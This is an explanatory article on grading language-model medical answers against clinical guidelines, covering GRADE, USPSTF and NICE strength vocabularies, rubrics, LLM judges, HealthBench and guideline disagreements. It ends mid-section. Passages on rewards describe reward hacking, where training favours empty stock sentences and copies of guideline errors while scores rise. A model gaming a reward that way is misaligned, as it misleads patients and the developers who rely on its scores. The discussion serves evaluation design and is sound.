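# Clinical practice guidelines as reference standards for grading medical answers from language models

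## What a clinical guideline is and how it can grade an answer

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which an expert body reviews the evidence on a health problem and recommends what clinicians should do for defined groups of patients. Researchers who test and train language models also use guidelines as a reference standard, which is what they compare a model's answer with to judge whether it is right. Much of the guidance they use comes from a few public bodies. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England and judges whether treatments are worth their cost. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of independent experts that recommends which screening tests and other preventive services American primary care should offer. The World Health Organization (WHO) writes guidelines for the governments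 and health workers of its member states.

Suppose a healthy 78-year-old man in the United States asks a chatbot whether he should have a screening test for bowel cancer. If he has never had one, a doctor would have good reason to say yes. If he had a clear colonoscopy at 70, the same doctor could reasonably tell him to stop screening, because polyps usually take years to turn into cancer and the procedure carries a small risk of bleeding or perforation. He could also reasonably decline because he dislikes the procedure more than he fears the disease.

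A program can check a sum by recalculating it and computer code by running it, but there is no similar way to check whether this man should have the test. He will either have it or not, and nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out. Trials measure average rates across thousands of people, not his own outcome. Even if he knew his exact odds, he would still have to weigh a possible injury next month against a possible cancer in ten years, and how much each matters is up to him. A grader therefore has to rely on somebody's judgement. A guideline provides a judgement that a committee has already made, usually with its reasons written down.

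### From a question to a recommendation

Most large guideline bodies now use some version of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations. More than 100 organisations, including WHO, have adopted it, according to an article on guideline quality in the *United European Gastroenterology Journal*. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) sets out the steps in order. A newer *GRADE Book* has been replacing it chapter by chapter since 2024, but the outline is much the same.

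The panel first defines the question by specifying the patients, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes. It rates each outcome as critical or as important but not critical. Reviewers then search systematically for every relevant study and estimate the intervention's effect on each outcome, with a range of uncertainty.

The next consideration is the certainty of evidence, which is how confident the panel is in those estimates. GRADE rates it as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, and the reviewers then adjust the rating. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons to lower it: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, inconsistent results, evidence from patients or outcomes somewhat different from those in question, estimates too imprecise to rely on, and signs that unfavourable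 studies went unpublished. Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would all have hidden the effect.

The panel then decides what to recommend. NICE states in *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, a chapter of its manual for committees, that "evidence alone cannot determine the content of a recommendation." The committee has to weigh benefits against harms and cost, and consider whether the health service could carry out the recommendation and whom it might disadvantage. Guyatt (2025) ranks these considerations in *Core GRADE 7*. For a decision about an individual patient, the balance of benefits, harms and burdens comes first, together with the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the decision is about a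 whole population.

Each recommendation has a direction, for or against, and a strength. A strong recommendation means the panel thinks nearly all informed patients should receive the recommended care. A conditional recommendation, labeled "weak" in older documents, means the choice depends on the patient.

The strength of a recommendation and the certainty of its evidence are separate judgements that are easily confused. Schünemann and colleagues give an example from lung cancer. High-quality evidence from several randomised trials showed that, for patients with locally advanced tumours that surgeons cannot remove, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolonged life by a few months on average but brought the harm and burden of chemotherapy. A panel may well recommend the combination only weakly, because some patients would choose the extra months and others would not. A strong recommendation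 can also rest on low-certainty evidence, though Guyatt reserves this for special circumstances. Graders therefore need to check both judgements, because a model could correctly tell a patient in the lung cancer example that "the evidence is excellent" and still wrongly conclude that he must have the chemotherapy.

### How GRADE, the USPSTF and NICE express strength

The USPSTF assigns letter grades by estimating a service's net benefit (benefits minus harms) and its certainty about that estimate, then looking up the combination in a grid. A service gets an A if there is high certainty that the net benefit is substantial. It gets a B if there is high certainty that the net benefit is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate or substantial. If certainty is at least moderate, a small net benefit gets a C and a zero or negative one gets a D. If certainty is low, the Task Force issues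 an I statement, for "insufficient", whatever the apparent size of the benefit.

NICE uses verbs rather than labels to show how strong a recommendation is. Strong recommendations begin with a directive such as "offer", "advise" or "do not offer", and weak ones begin with "consider". *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of each from recent NICE guidelines. Clinicians should "advise" a woman who has had weight-loss surgery and is planning a pregnancy to contact her surgical unit about folic acid and other micronutrients. They should "consider" brief motivational interviewing for people with gambling problems who are reluctant to seek help.

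The table sets the three vocabularies side by side. The rows match only roughly.

| The panel's view | GRADE | USPSTF | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits clearly outweigh harms | Strong, for | A or B | "Offer", "advise" |
| The balance is close, or the benefit small | Conditional, for | C | "Consider" |
| No benefit, or harms outweigh benefits | Strong, against | D | "Do not offer" |
| The evidence is too thin to judge | Usually conditional, or no recommendation | I statement | A recommendation by consensus, a call for research, "do not offer", or no recommendation |

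The last row is the most problematic. NICE allows its committees to recommend strongly against an intervention when evidence that it works is missing or too uncertain. In the same situation, the USPSTF would publish an I statement, which it does not count as a recommendation. A model that advised against the service would score well by the NICE standard, but the correct answer by the USPSTF standard is that the evidence is insufficient. The middle row has a similar flaw, since a GRADE panel can make a recommendation conditional because the evidence is weak, whereas a USPSTF C grade always implies at least moderate certainty.

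NICE and the USPSTF also treat cost differently. NICE tells its committees that they should not usually offer interventions that are not cost effective, so cost may be the reason for a "do not offer" recommendation. The USPSTF does not consider financial cost when assigning grades.

### Turning one recommendation into a grading key

An existing recommendation covers the 78-year-old man. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, the USPSTF grades screening for colorectal cancer B for adults aged 45 to 49, A for those aged 50 to 75, and C for those over 75. To mark a chatbot's answer against this, someone has to break the recommendation into parts that a grader can check, and each part takes some effort.

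The first part is the population. Shortening it to "adults over 75" leaves out the upper limit, because the USPSTF's May 2021 statement stops at 85. The USPSTF also limits all its recommendations to people without signs or symptoms of the condition. That limit appears in its procedure manual, so a grader who copied only the sentence containing the letter grade could miss it. Age bands also leave out differences between patients. A man's prospects barely change between his 75th and 76th birthdays, yet the grade drops from A to C, and the answer key has the same grade for a frail man of 78 as for a very fit one.

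The key also needs a trigger, the situation in which the recommendation should come up. Guideline panels often leave this unwritten because the doctor seeing the patient recognizes it. Here the patient has asked about cancer screening, so the trigger is clear. If he had asked about his knee instead, whoever writes the key would have to decide whether a good answer should mention screening at all, which the recommendation doesn't cover.

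The recommended action is harder to grade. Grade C means offering the service selectively, based on professional judgement and the patient's preferences. A grader cannot observe judgement in a paragraph, so the answer key has to replace it with things the grader can see, such as whether the answer brings up the patient's general health, asks about earlier tests and leaves room for what he wants. An answer that mechanically recited these considerations would meet the criteria as well as a thoughtful one, even if it left the patient no better informed.

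Exceptions to a recommendation are often stated somewhere else. If the man mentions blood in his stool, he needs an investigation, and the screening recommendation no longer applies. People with inflammatory bowel disease or an inherited cancer syndrome follow other schedules. NICE deliberately spreads such material even more widely. Under its manual, committees should usually leave doses and contraindications to the national formulary, and should not restate the general principles of shared decision-making, which have their own guidelines. A key built from a single NICE recommendation may therefore lack the information needed to judge whether the dose in an answer would be safe.

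The strength of a recommendation determines what counts as an error. Screening has an A for a man of 60, so an answer that failed to recommend it would be wrong. For the man of 78, where the grade is C, neither "yes" nor "no" is wrong in itself, but giving either one flatly without knowing anything about him is. Two thirds of the Task Force's members must vote for a recommendation, but the minutes do not record the count and dissenters publish no minority report, so a grader cannot tell whether a C was unanimous or contested.

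The key should include the guideline's date because panels revise their recommendations and sometimes change what the grades mean. The USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, for example, changed grade C from a permission to a qualified recommendation. An older wording said clinicians "may provide" the service to selected patients, while the current one recommends offering it selectively. Anyone who reuses the key also has to check that no later edition has replaced the one from 2021.

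Finally, a guideline may apply only in certain countries. The USPSTF writes for people living in the United States and warns that its recommendations may not apply where disease patterns or health systems differ markedly. If the patient's country isn't clear from the question, the grader has to assume one, and the model's answer may be based on another.

Once all seven parts of the key are filled in, a grader can use it to mark answers to the opening question. "You are past the age for this" and "book a colonoscopy" both fail. An answer passes if it explains why the decision is open at 78 and asks about his health and previous tests. Requiring those questions is fair only because he gave so little information. If he had said that he was fit, had never had a test and wanted one, "yes, that is reasonable" would be a good answer, and a key that still required the questions would unfairly penalize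 it.

### Rubrics, judges and rewards

Evaluators usually write such a key as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an open-ended answer. Physicians sometimes write the criteria from their own expertise, but here the criteria come from the guideline. For the 78-year-old man, a rubric might give three points for raising his general health, three for asking about earlier screening, three for asking about his preferences and one for telling him which symptoms need prompt attention. The score is the points earned divided by the ten available, so an answer that omits only his preferences gets 0.7. These weights are invented for illustration, but someone has to choose the weights for any real rubric too, because a guideline panel states how strongly it recommends an action and not how many points the action should earn.

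Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a score. Some papers call this model an autorater. Language models can also extract the rubric's criteria from the guideline text before grading begins.

The judge's measurement is usually called adherence, meaning agreement between an answer and the guideline that serves as its reference standard, but the term covers rather different measurements. Tan and colleagues extract each recommendation's strength, context, action and date, but their judge records only whether the recommendation appears in the answer (1) or not (0). Omitting a "consider" recommendation therefore lowers the score as much as omitting an "offer" recommendation. The judge can also accept an answer that is less specific than the guideline. In one case,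 the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for advanced melanoma of the eye. The model mentioned only that "immunotherapy or targeted treatments" might be options, and the judge passed the answer because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, grade answers by how much a departure from the recommendation matters. They take their criteria from BMJ Best Practice, a digest of guidelines and evidence for use during care. Their judge gives 4 to a plan that matches the recommendation or makes an equally appropriate choice, such as another drug of the same class. A suboptimal but safe plan gets 3. A clinically significant omission without immediate risk of severe harm gets 2, and a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening warning sign gets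 1. Adherence is the share of answers that score 4, so 60 per cent adherence here would not describe the same performance as 60 per cent in the other paper. This method seems closer to how a senior doctor would mark a junior's plan, but it makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to decide what counts as equally appropriate.

Besides measuring a model with the score, developers can use it as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase. For each of many questions, the model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

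A defect in the key does more damage in training than in a test. Suppose the judge gives the three points for preferences to any answer with a sentence about them, however empty. In a test, some answers get points they don't deserve, but the ranking may hardly change if every model benefits about equally. In training, the algorithm reinforces the empty sentence, and the model may soon produce it for everyone, including the 60-year-old man for whom screening is graded A and who needed a clear recommendation. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the model gets no better at what the reward was meant to measure. The developers would not discover the problem by grading the trained model with the same key, because the training raised its score on that key.

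## The argument for guidelines as the standard, and its limits

To decide how a grading key should judge answers, evaluators can use guidelines, ask practising clinicians what a good answer should contain, or follow patients to see how they fare. Much of the argument for guidelines comes from problems with the other two methods.

### Clinicians' opinion

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test that relies on clinicians' opinion. It consists of 5,000 conversations in which a patient or a health professional asks a model for help. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for grading the replies. BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points.

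Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for referring her to her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical details and 2 for being too technical. An LLM judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is the total divided by the 22 points available. A reply that ignored her fear but earned all the other points and lost none would score 16 out of 22, or 0.73.

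Physicians have authority here because they hold such conversations for a living and are responsible for the results. They notice things that a guideline may not cover. A diabetes guideline would help a grader award the points for explaining insulin, but would help less with the points for responding to her fear. According to Inspect Evals, a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy, 39 per cent concern completeness, and 28 per cent concern awareness of context, communication and following the user's instructions. An evaluator who replaced the physicians with guidelines would struggle to find a source for much of that 28 per cent.

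Grading by physician opinion takes a lot of physicians' time, because they have to write new criteria for every new conversation. Google Research found that raters took about half as long, and agreed more, when they judged replies against yes-or-no criteria instead of scoring them on a scale, but this doesn't make the criteria faster to write.

Physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on whether replies met 34 shared criteria. Physicians who graded the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The paper also reports that OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 per cent, about the same as agreement between physicians and the LLM judge.

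Those figures slightly overstate how well the physicians agreed, because some agreement comes from chance. Overall, they marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time. Two physicians who did that at random would agree in about 65 per cent of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. An agreement rate of 77.5 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.36. This is a rough calculation that assumes two graders for every case, which was true of 94 per cent of them.

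Differences between individual physicians, such as how harshly they grade, account for just 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades. Missing information matters more. Physicians split in 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they split in 13.4 per cent, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. This weakens the case that guidelines will make graders agree, because graders can look up what a panel recommends for a man of 78 but still not know whether he had a colonoscopy at 70. However, these categories explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

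Agreement among physicians also wouldn't reveal a bias they all share. When OpenAI asked physicians to write replies without AI help, the replies scored 0.13 on HealthBench. Physicians who could work from replies by April 2025 models scored 0.48, and those models scored 0.49 on their own. The unaided replies may have been that poor. It seems at least as likely that the physicians who wrote the grading criteria listed everything a reply could usefully contain, and that physicians writing to a patient don't try to include all of it.

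HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, partly addresses this problem by adjusting scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a larger set of tests, describes it as a collection of clinicians' professional queries, each with its own physician-written rubric. The queries cover consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The headline's claim is about how well replies match what other physicians wanted to see, so it depends on the same kind of authority as the original test.

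### Patient outcomes

Patient outcomes have the strongest claim to authority of the three standards, because physician judgment and guidelines are both meant to predict them. If patients who followed a model's advice lived longer than patients who didn't, it would hardly matter that a physician or a guideline panel disagreed with it. But outcomes are also by far the most expensive standard to collect.

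In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts rated the treatment plans in the model group more highly, but the trial could not establish whether fewer treatments failed. Failures were rare, at about 2 per cent in both groups. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, and more if each clinician treated many patients. Enrolment in Kenya ended in July 2025 and the results appeared in June 2026, by which time developers had released several newer models. Trials like this are too slow to score the thousands of answers that a training run requires.

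Outcomes also depend on much besides the advice. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients*, a review of how hospitals measure quality, points out that outcomes reflect the team, the system and the patient, so measures of what a clinician did are better for judging that clinician. The link between outcomes and quality of care is unreliable even across whole hospitals. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* reviewed 36 studies of whether hospitals with more deaths than expected give worse care, and found that studies with the same approach drew conflicting conclusions. For a single patient, chance can outweigh everything else, as when a man suffers a perforation from a colonoscopy that was sensible to recommend.

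Someone also has to decide which outcomes count and for how long. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers chose a limit of 14 days, and experts judged which events within it were treatment failures. Opinion can therefore affect the result under this standard too, although less.

A guideline panel uses clinicians' judgement to turn the outcomes of completed trials into advice for new patients. The public or the profession has already paid for that work, so evaluators can reuse it. Bergamaschi and colleagues, for example, used an automated pipeline to produce 3,200 test scenarios from BMJ Best Practice without asking physicians to write a rubric for each one. They call such references a "living reference standard" because editors update them and maintain separate regional editions. A guideline can still be wrong for a patient if the evidence has changed since publication, if the patient differs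 from the people in the trials, or if the patient lives where the panel's assumptions don't hold.

### The proposal to anchor rewards in guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, make the most direct case for replacing expert opinion with guidelines. They object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion even when stronger evidence exists, which risks making regional biases and individual clinicians' habits the standard for everyone. They think the problem is worst in poorer countries, because HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases too little for their importance there and its criteria may not match local guidelines.

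Their remedy is to base rewards on version-controlled guidelines, together with systematic reviews and GRADE ratings of the evidence. Version control means storing each dated edition so that anyone can see which text produced a score. They would keep HealthBench's published rubrics and continue to involve physicians. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, record that the Kenyan team worked from Kenyan, South African and WHO guidelines and ran no evaluation. Evidence on whether the four parts of the proposal could work therefore has to come from other projects.

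Rubric-to-guideline linkage would connect each criterion with the guideline text that supports it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind in Chinese, with 6,411 criteria. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to a specific passage in a specific version of a source. A program compares each criterion with its source and flags any criterion that has too little evidence or evidence that doesn't apply to the patient in the case. Physicians then review the flags and revise the criteria.

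When three physicians who had not written the rubrics graded one model's replies to 159 cases, kappa averaged 0.81, far above the roughly 0.36 for HealthBench. The two tests have different questions and criteria, so linking the rubrics to guidelines may explain only part of the gap. The physicians judged fairly reliably whether a reply had the right calculation, but on criteria about applying the evidence to the patient, which is the harder part of a doctor's work, their individual kappas fell to between 0.48 and 0.69.

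High agreement also doesn't show that a key is correct. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test about kidney disease, is unusually explicit about this limitation. Its lead investigator wrote the answer key and a second rater applied it, so their agreement shows only that two people could use the key consistently. A link to a guideline helps because a critic can look up the passage and dispute it.

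However, the passage may not cite any evidence. *MedProbeBench* (2026) divides WHO's reference volumes on tumours into separate claims, only 43 per cent of which carry a citation, mainly because definitions and descriptions usually don't. Linkage can also lead evaluators to require citations from the model. Zhao and colleagues gave points for "evidence matching" only when a reply stated the relevant rule and named a source for it. Models averaged 0.165 on those criteria and 0.366 on applying the evidence, so they often used a rule correctly without naming its source, which might not matter to a patient.

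Tracking guideline editions would at least prevent some simple mistakes. In one example from *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neurologist asks about the "updated 2022" American guidelines on preventing a second stroke, although the most commonly cited edition dates from 2021. Language models then wrote rubrics for the question, and their references to guidelines varied in accuracy. A grader with a stored set of editions could have caught the wrong date before it affected a reward.

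**Evidence-weighted scoring** would give more weight to criteria with better evidence. *GAPS* (2025) shows one way to collect the evidence ratings this needs. Its program writes rubrics by searching guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials and finally observational studies. If it finds no high-certainty recommendation, it may use one that it labels as low certainty.

Such ratings are hard to turn into points because high-certainty evidence can support a weak recommendation, as with chemotherapy for inoperable lung cancer. If points depended on certainty alone, a reply that left that choice to the patient would lose many points for not recommending chemotherapy. It would be more sensible to use certainty to decide how confidently the reply should describe the benefit, and the strength of the recommendation to decide whether leaving out the treatment counts as a mistake.

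Weighting by certainty could also work against the goals of Mutisya and colleagues. Diseases with little research funding tend to have fewer large trials and therefore less high-certainty evidence. If the same rubric covered a neglected tropical disease and a common heart condition, answers about the heart condition would earn more points, and training would push the model to improve on it first. An evaluator could avoid this by giving every disease the same total points and using certainty only to divide them within each disease.

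**Contextual override** would let graders set a recommendation aside because of the circumstances of a case. The rating guide in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in Kenyan clinics, has such rules. Under the guide, raters should refer to the WHO malaria guidelines and count a missing malaria test as a critical omission when a patient has a fever with no clear source of infection. But they should not penalise clinicians when an ordered test has no result, because patients often can't afford the test. A grader using only an international guideline would probably have marked those clinicians down.

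Overrides used in a training reward need firm conditions. If the judge waived a missing test whenever the reply mentioned cost, training would teach the model to mention cost, just as it would teach it to add the empty sentence about preferences. The waiver should therefore depend only on facts in the patient's description.

**Delayed outcome feedback** would base part of the reward on what later happened to patients, which could correct for a guideline that turned out to be wrong. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a training method for decisions about hospital patients, approximates this with past patient records. A language model that can see the rest of the patient's stay writes each rubric, while the model in training sees only the earlier part and its score. This avoids waiting for outcomes, but the rubrics draw on both what happened to the patient and what the care team did next. The model is therefore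 rewarded partly for matching the team's decisions, whether or not they were right, and the record cannot show how the patient would have fared under another plan.

### Why a guideline is only semi-objective

Guideline panels rely heavily on expert opinion, which weakens the case against HealthBench. For example, NICE makes recommendations by consensus, and the USPSTF votes on its recommendations. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that BMJ Best Practice offers expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or equivocal.

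Guideline panels would still need to use judgement even if they had better trials. In an invented example, screening 1,000 people in their late seventies prevents two deaths from cancer and causes five serious bleeds. One panel might call this a moderate benefit and recommend the test to everyone in the group, while another might call it small and leave the choice to each patient. Both panels could have read the same trials correctly and made the same calculations, but they would disagree about how many serious bleeds are acceptable to prevent one death.

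A guideline can therefore fairly be called semi-objective. Anyone can check that the USPSTF gives bowel cancer screening a C grade for a 78-year-old man, when it issued that grade and what procedure it says it follows. But deciding whether the benefit justifies the risk takes judgement, and even a well-informed judgement can't be checked in the same way.

The part of a guideline that graders can check is still useful. Two graders who both think a C recommendation should be a B can agree that a reply matches the C, and someone who thinks the whole recommendation is mistaken knows which document and studies to dispute. HealthBench's criteria are also public, but a reader who doubts one of them has less to examine. Zhao and colleagues observe that the people who write benchmark criteria seldom link them to supporting evidence. Mutisya and colleagues seem right on this point, although guidelines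 have the advantage because their reasons are published, not because they are free of opinion.

Their worry about regional bias supports guidelines less clearly, because a national panel may well have a narrower outlook than 262 physicians from 60 countries. Guidelines help only if the evaluator chooses the one written for the patient's country, and that choice then becomes part of the standard.

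### Scoring against an imperfect reference

Even a good recommendation will be wrong for some of the people it covers. Bergamaschi and colleagues accept that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard care, such as a patient's other illnesses or preferences, or what the local hospital can provide. These exceptions affect scores based on guidelines.

Suppose every case offers two options, and only one of them is right for the patient. Let *g* be how often the guideline picks the right option and *a* how often the model does, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability *ga*. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong option to choose, and this has probability (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*). The expected score is the sum:

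agreement = *ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)

The table gives the results for a guideline that is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Model | Right for the patient | Agreement with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0.90 |
| Makes few mistakes, independently of the guideline | 95% | 0.86 |
| Makes as many mistakes as the guideline, independently | 90% | 0.82 |
| Copies the guideline | 90% | 1.00 |

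The model that copies the guideline ranks first, above a model that never makes a mistake. It also scores 18 points higher than an equally accurate model, only because its mistakes match the guideline's.

If mistakes were independent, this would do little harm to a ranking. Each extra percentage point of accuracy would add 2*g* − 1 points to the score, which is 0.8 here, so better models would still score higher. An evaluator who knew *g* could calculate from a score of 0.86 that a model's accuracy was 95 per cent. At *g* = 0.7, each point of accuracy would add only 0.4 points, and at *g* = 0.5 the score would contain no information about accuracy.

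A model's errors are unlikely to be independent of errors in the guidelines, though, because developers train models on text that includes guidelines and many articles repeating them. Without independence, the score can vary widely. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues in which experts reproduce the reference standard only 70 per cent of the time, and a model's agreement with it can then lie anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. The range is the same when there are two possible answers and the model and reference are each right for 70 per cent of patients. They agree 40 per cent of the time if they never err on the same patient, and 100 per cent of the time if they err on exactly the same patients.

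The score does more harm when it is used as a training reward. With *g* = 0.9, a model can score above 0.90 only by giving the guideline's answer to some patients for whom it is wrong. Training that raises the score past that point teaches the model to repeat the guideline's mistakes, and the developers will see the higher score as progress.

Contextual override could help more than any other part of the proposal, because it would correct the answer key for exactly these patients, but it is useful only if reviewers rarely override a guideline that is right. Suppose reviewers spot and correct half of the 10 per cent of cases where the guideline is wrong, which adds 5 points to *g*. If they also mistakenly override 5 per cent of the cases where it is right, they lose 4.5 points, and *g* rises only from 0.90 to 0.905. The same reviewers would raise *g* much more if the guideline were wrong more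 often.

The formula works for any reference standard, including a group of physicians, so the choice between physicians and a guideline should depend largely on which has the higher *g* for the questions in the test. Measuring *g* directly would require knowing the right answer for each patient, and an evaluator who knew that wouldn't need a reference standard. Disagreement between guidelines gives indirect evidence. If there were only two options and two bodies gave opposite advice for 20 per cent of patients, one of them would be wrong each time, so their average error rate would be at least 10 per cent. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both could be wrong.

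## Where guidelines from different bodies disagree

Guidelines agree far more on some questions than on others. *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines* (Philip, Beaney and colleagues, 2021) compared 48 guidelines on high blood pressure from 45 countries and territories. Of the 46 that gave a diagnostic threshold, 44 used 140/90 mmHg. Drug recommendations varied much more, with eight different recommendations for the first step of treatment and 17 for the second. An evaluator could therefore use almost any of these guidelines to grade answers about diagnosis, but many scores on second-step treatment would depend on which guideline was chosen.

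The rate of disagreement also depends on what counts as disagreeing. In *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023) compared seven WHO recommendations on chest imaging for people with known or possible Covid-19 with those from other bodies. They found 89 recommendations on the same topics, but only 44 covered similar enough patients and tests to compare. Eight of the 44 matched WHO's in both direction and strength, 28 differed only in strength, and eight differed in direction. The disagreement rate is therefore 82 per cent if differences in strength count, and 18 per cent if only differences in direction do. A judge that checks only whether an answer mentions the recommended action, like the one Tan and colleagues used, would miss most of these conflicts.

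Only one of the 44 recommendations matched WHO's question exactly, so an evaluator can't halve the 18 per cent to get a minimum error rate, as they could if two bodies gave opposite advice to the same patients. The other bodies' guidance also dated from the first months of the pandemic and had a median quality score of 21 out of 100.

Guidelines written in calmer conditions still differ a good deal. *Concordance of recommendations across clinical practice guidelines for the management of hypertension* compared six Southeast Asian guidelines with the main American and European ones. The Southeast Asian guidelines agreed with 60 per cent of the American recommendations and 65 per cent of the European ones. These figures exclude a few recommendations that the researchers could not rate for any of the six.

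### Breast screening in the United States and England

Suppose a 43-year-old woman with no symptoms and an average risk of breast cancer asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. In April 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended screening every two years from age 40 to 74 (grade B). The NHS programme in England first invites women between 50 and 53, then every three years until they turn 71. A woman who followed the US recommendation fully would have 18 screening mammograms, compared with about seven if she accepted every English invitation.

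Consider a 43-year-old woman who asks a chatbot whether she needs a mammogram. The reply "Yes, have one now and then every two years" would pass under the USPSTF standard but fail under the English one, because the English programme doesn't offer routine screening at 43 and she would probably have to pay for a private test. The reply "You don't need one yet, and you will get an invitation in your early fifties" would get the opposite grades. A grader who didn't know where she lives couldn't find a medical error in either reply.

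The two bodies agree on which test to use. *Screening for Breast Cancer*, a comparison of 14 guidelines issued between 2014 and 2022, found a consensus that mammography is the best screening method for women at average risk. Graders in both countries could therefore use the same answer key if the question were only which test to use.

American bodies also disagree with each other. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (Zadrozny and Garbayo, 2018) quotes advice from three of them for women aged 50 to 74. One recommended a mammogram and a breast examination every year, and another recommended a mammogram every two years. The third recommended yearly mammograms until 54, then a choice between having one every year or every two years.

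Zadrozny and Garbayo treat each recommendation as a set of permitted actions and ask whether the sets overlap. They call differing recommendations a disagreement if they overlap and a contradiction if they don't. Recommendations on exercise usually overlap. For example, exercising for 30 minutes every day meets both a recommendation of at least 150 minutes a week and one of 150 to 300. For a 57-year-old woman, a yearly mammogram meets the recommendations of two of the three bodies and one every two years meets those of a different pair, but no interval meets all three. She can't resolve this by choosing the more frequent test, as she could by exercising more, because more frequent screening also produces more false alarms.

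### The threshold for high blood pressure

A 58-year-old man's blood pressure averages 134/84 at his doctor's clinic. He doesn't have diabetes or heart disease, but risk calculators put him at high risk of a heart attack or stroke. He asks whether he has high blood pressure and whether he needs medication for it.

| Guidance | Does he have high blood pressure? | Should he take a drug? |
|---|---|---|
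| American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, 2025 | Yes, stage 1 | Yes, along with changes to diet and exercise |
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | No, it is "elevated" | Yes, if it is still at least 130/80 after three months of those changes |
| NICE | No | No |

A reply telling the patient that he has stage 1 hypertension and should start a drug now would be correct on both points under the American guideline and incorrect on both under NICE. Under the European guideline, the diagnosis would be incorrect, and he should start the drug three months later.

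The European society agrees with NICE on how to diagnose hypertension but is closer to the American bodies on how to treat it. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, a review of 32 guidelines, groups the European and American bodies together because both have lowered their thresholds and targets, while NICE and WHO have stayed at 140/90. A comparison of definitions alone would group the European society with NICE. Because two guidelines can agree on one criterion and differ on another for the same disease, an evaluator has to check each criterion in the key.

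The same blood pressure reading can also mean different things in different patients. Akankwasa, Kakooza and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Blood Pressure Thresholds in Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy*, found that guidelines on high blood pressure in pregnancy differ too, leading to inconsistent care.

### Why the answers differ

Only some of these conflicts mean that a body has made a mistake, so a grader needs to know what caused them, which can be hard to find out. Yaacoub and colleagues tried to explain the conflicts over chest scans but couldn't, because the WHO guideline didn't include enough detail about how its panel had weighed each consideration.

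Guidelines sometimes disagree because one body had newer evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) examined 12 Chinese guidelines, including their advice on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Guidelines from different years set different levels of kidney function below which doctors should avoid the drugs, because the evidence was changing quickly. In such cases the older limit is probably wrong, and a grader can usually resolve the disagreement by using the later guideline.

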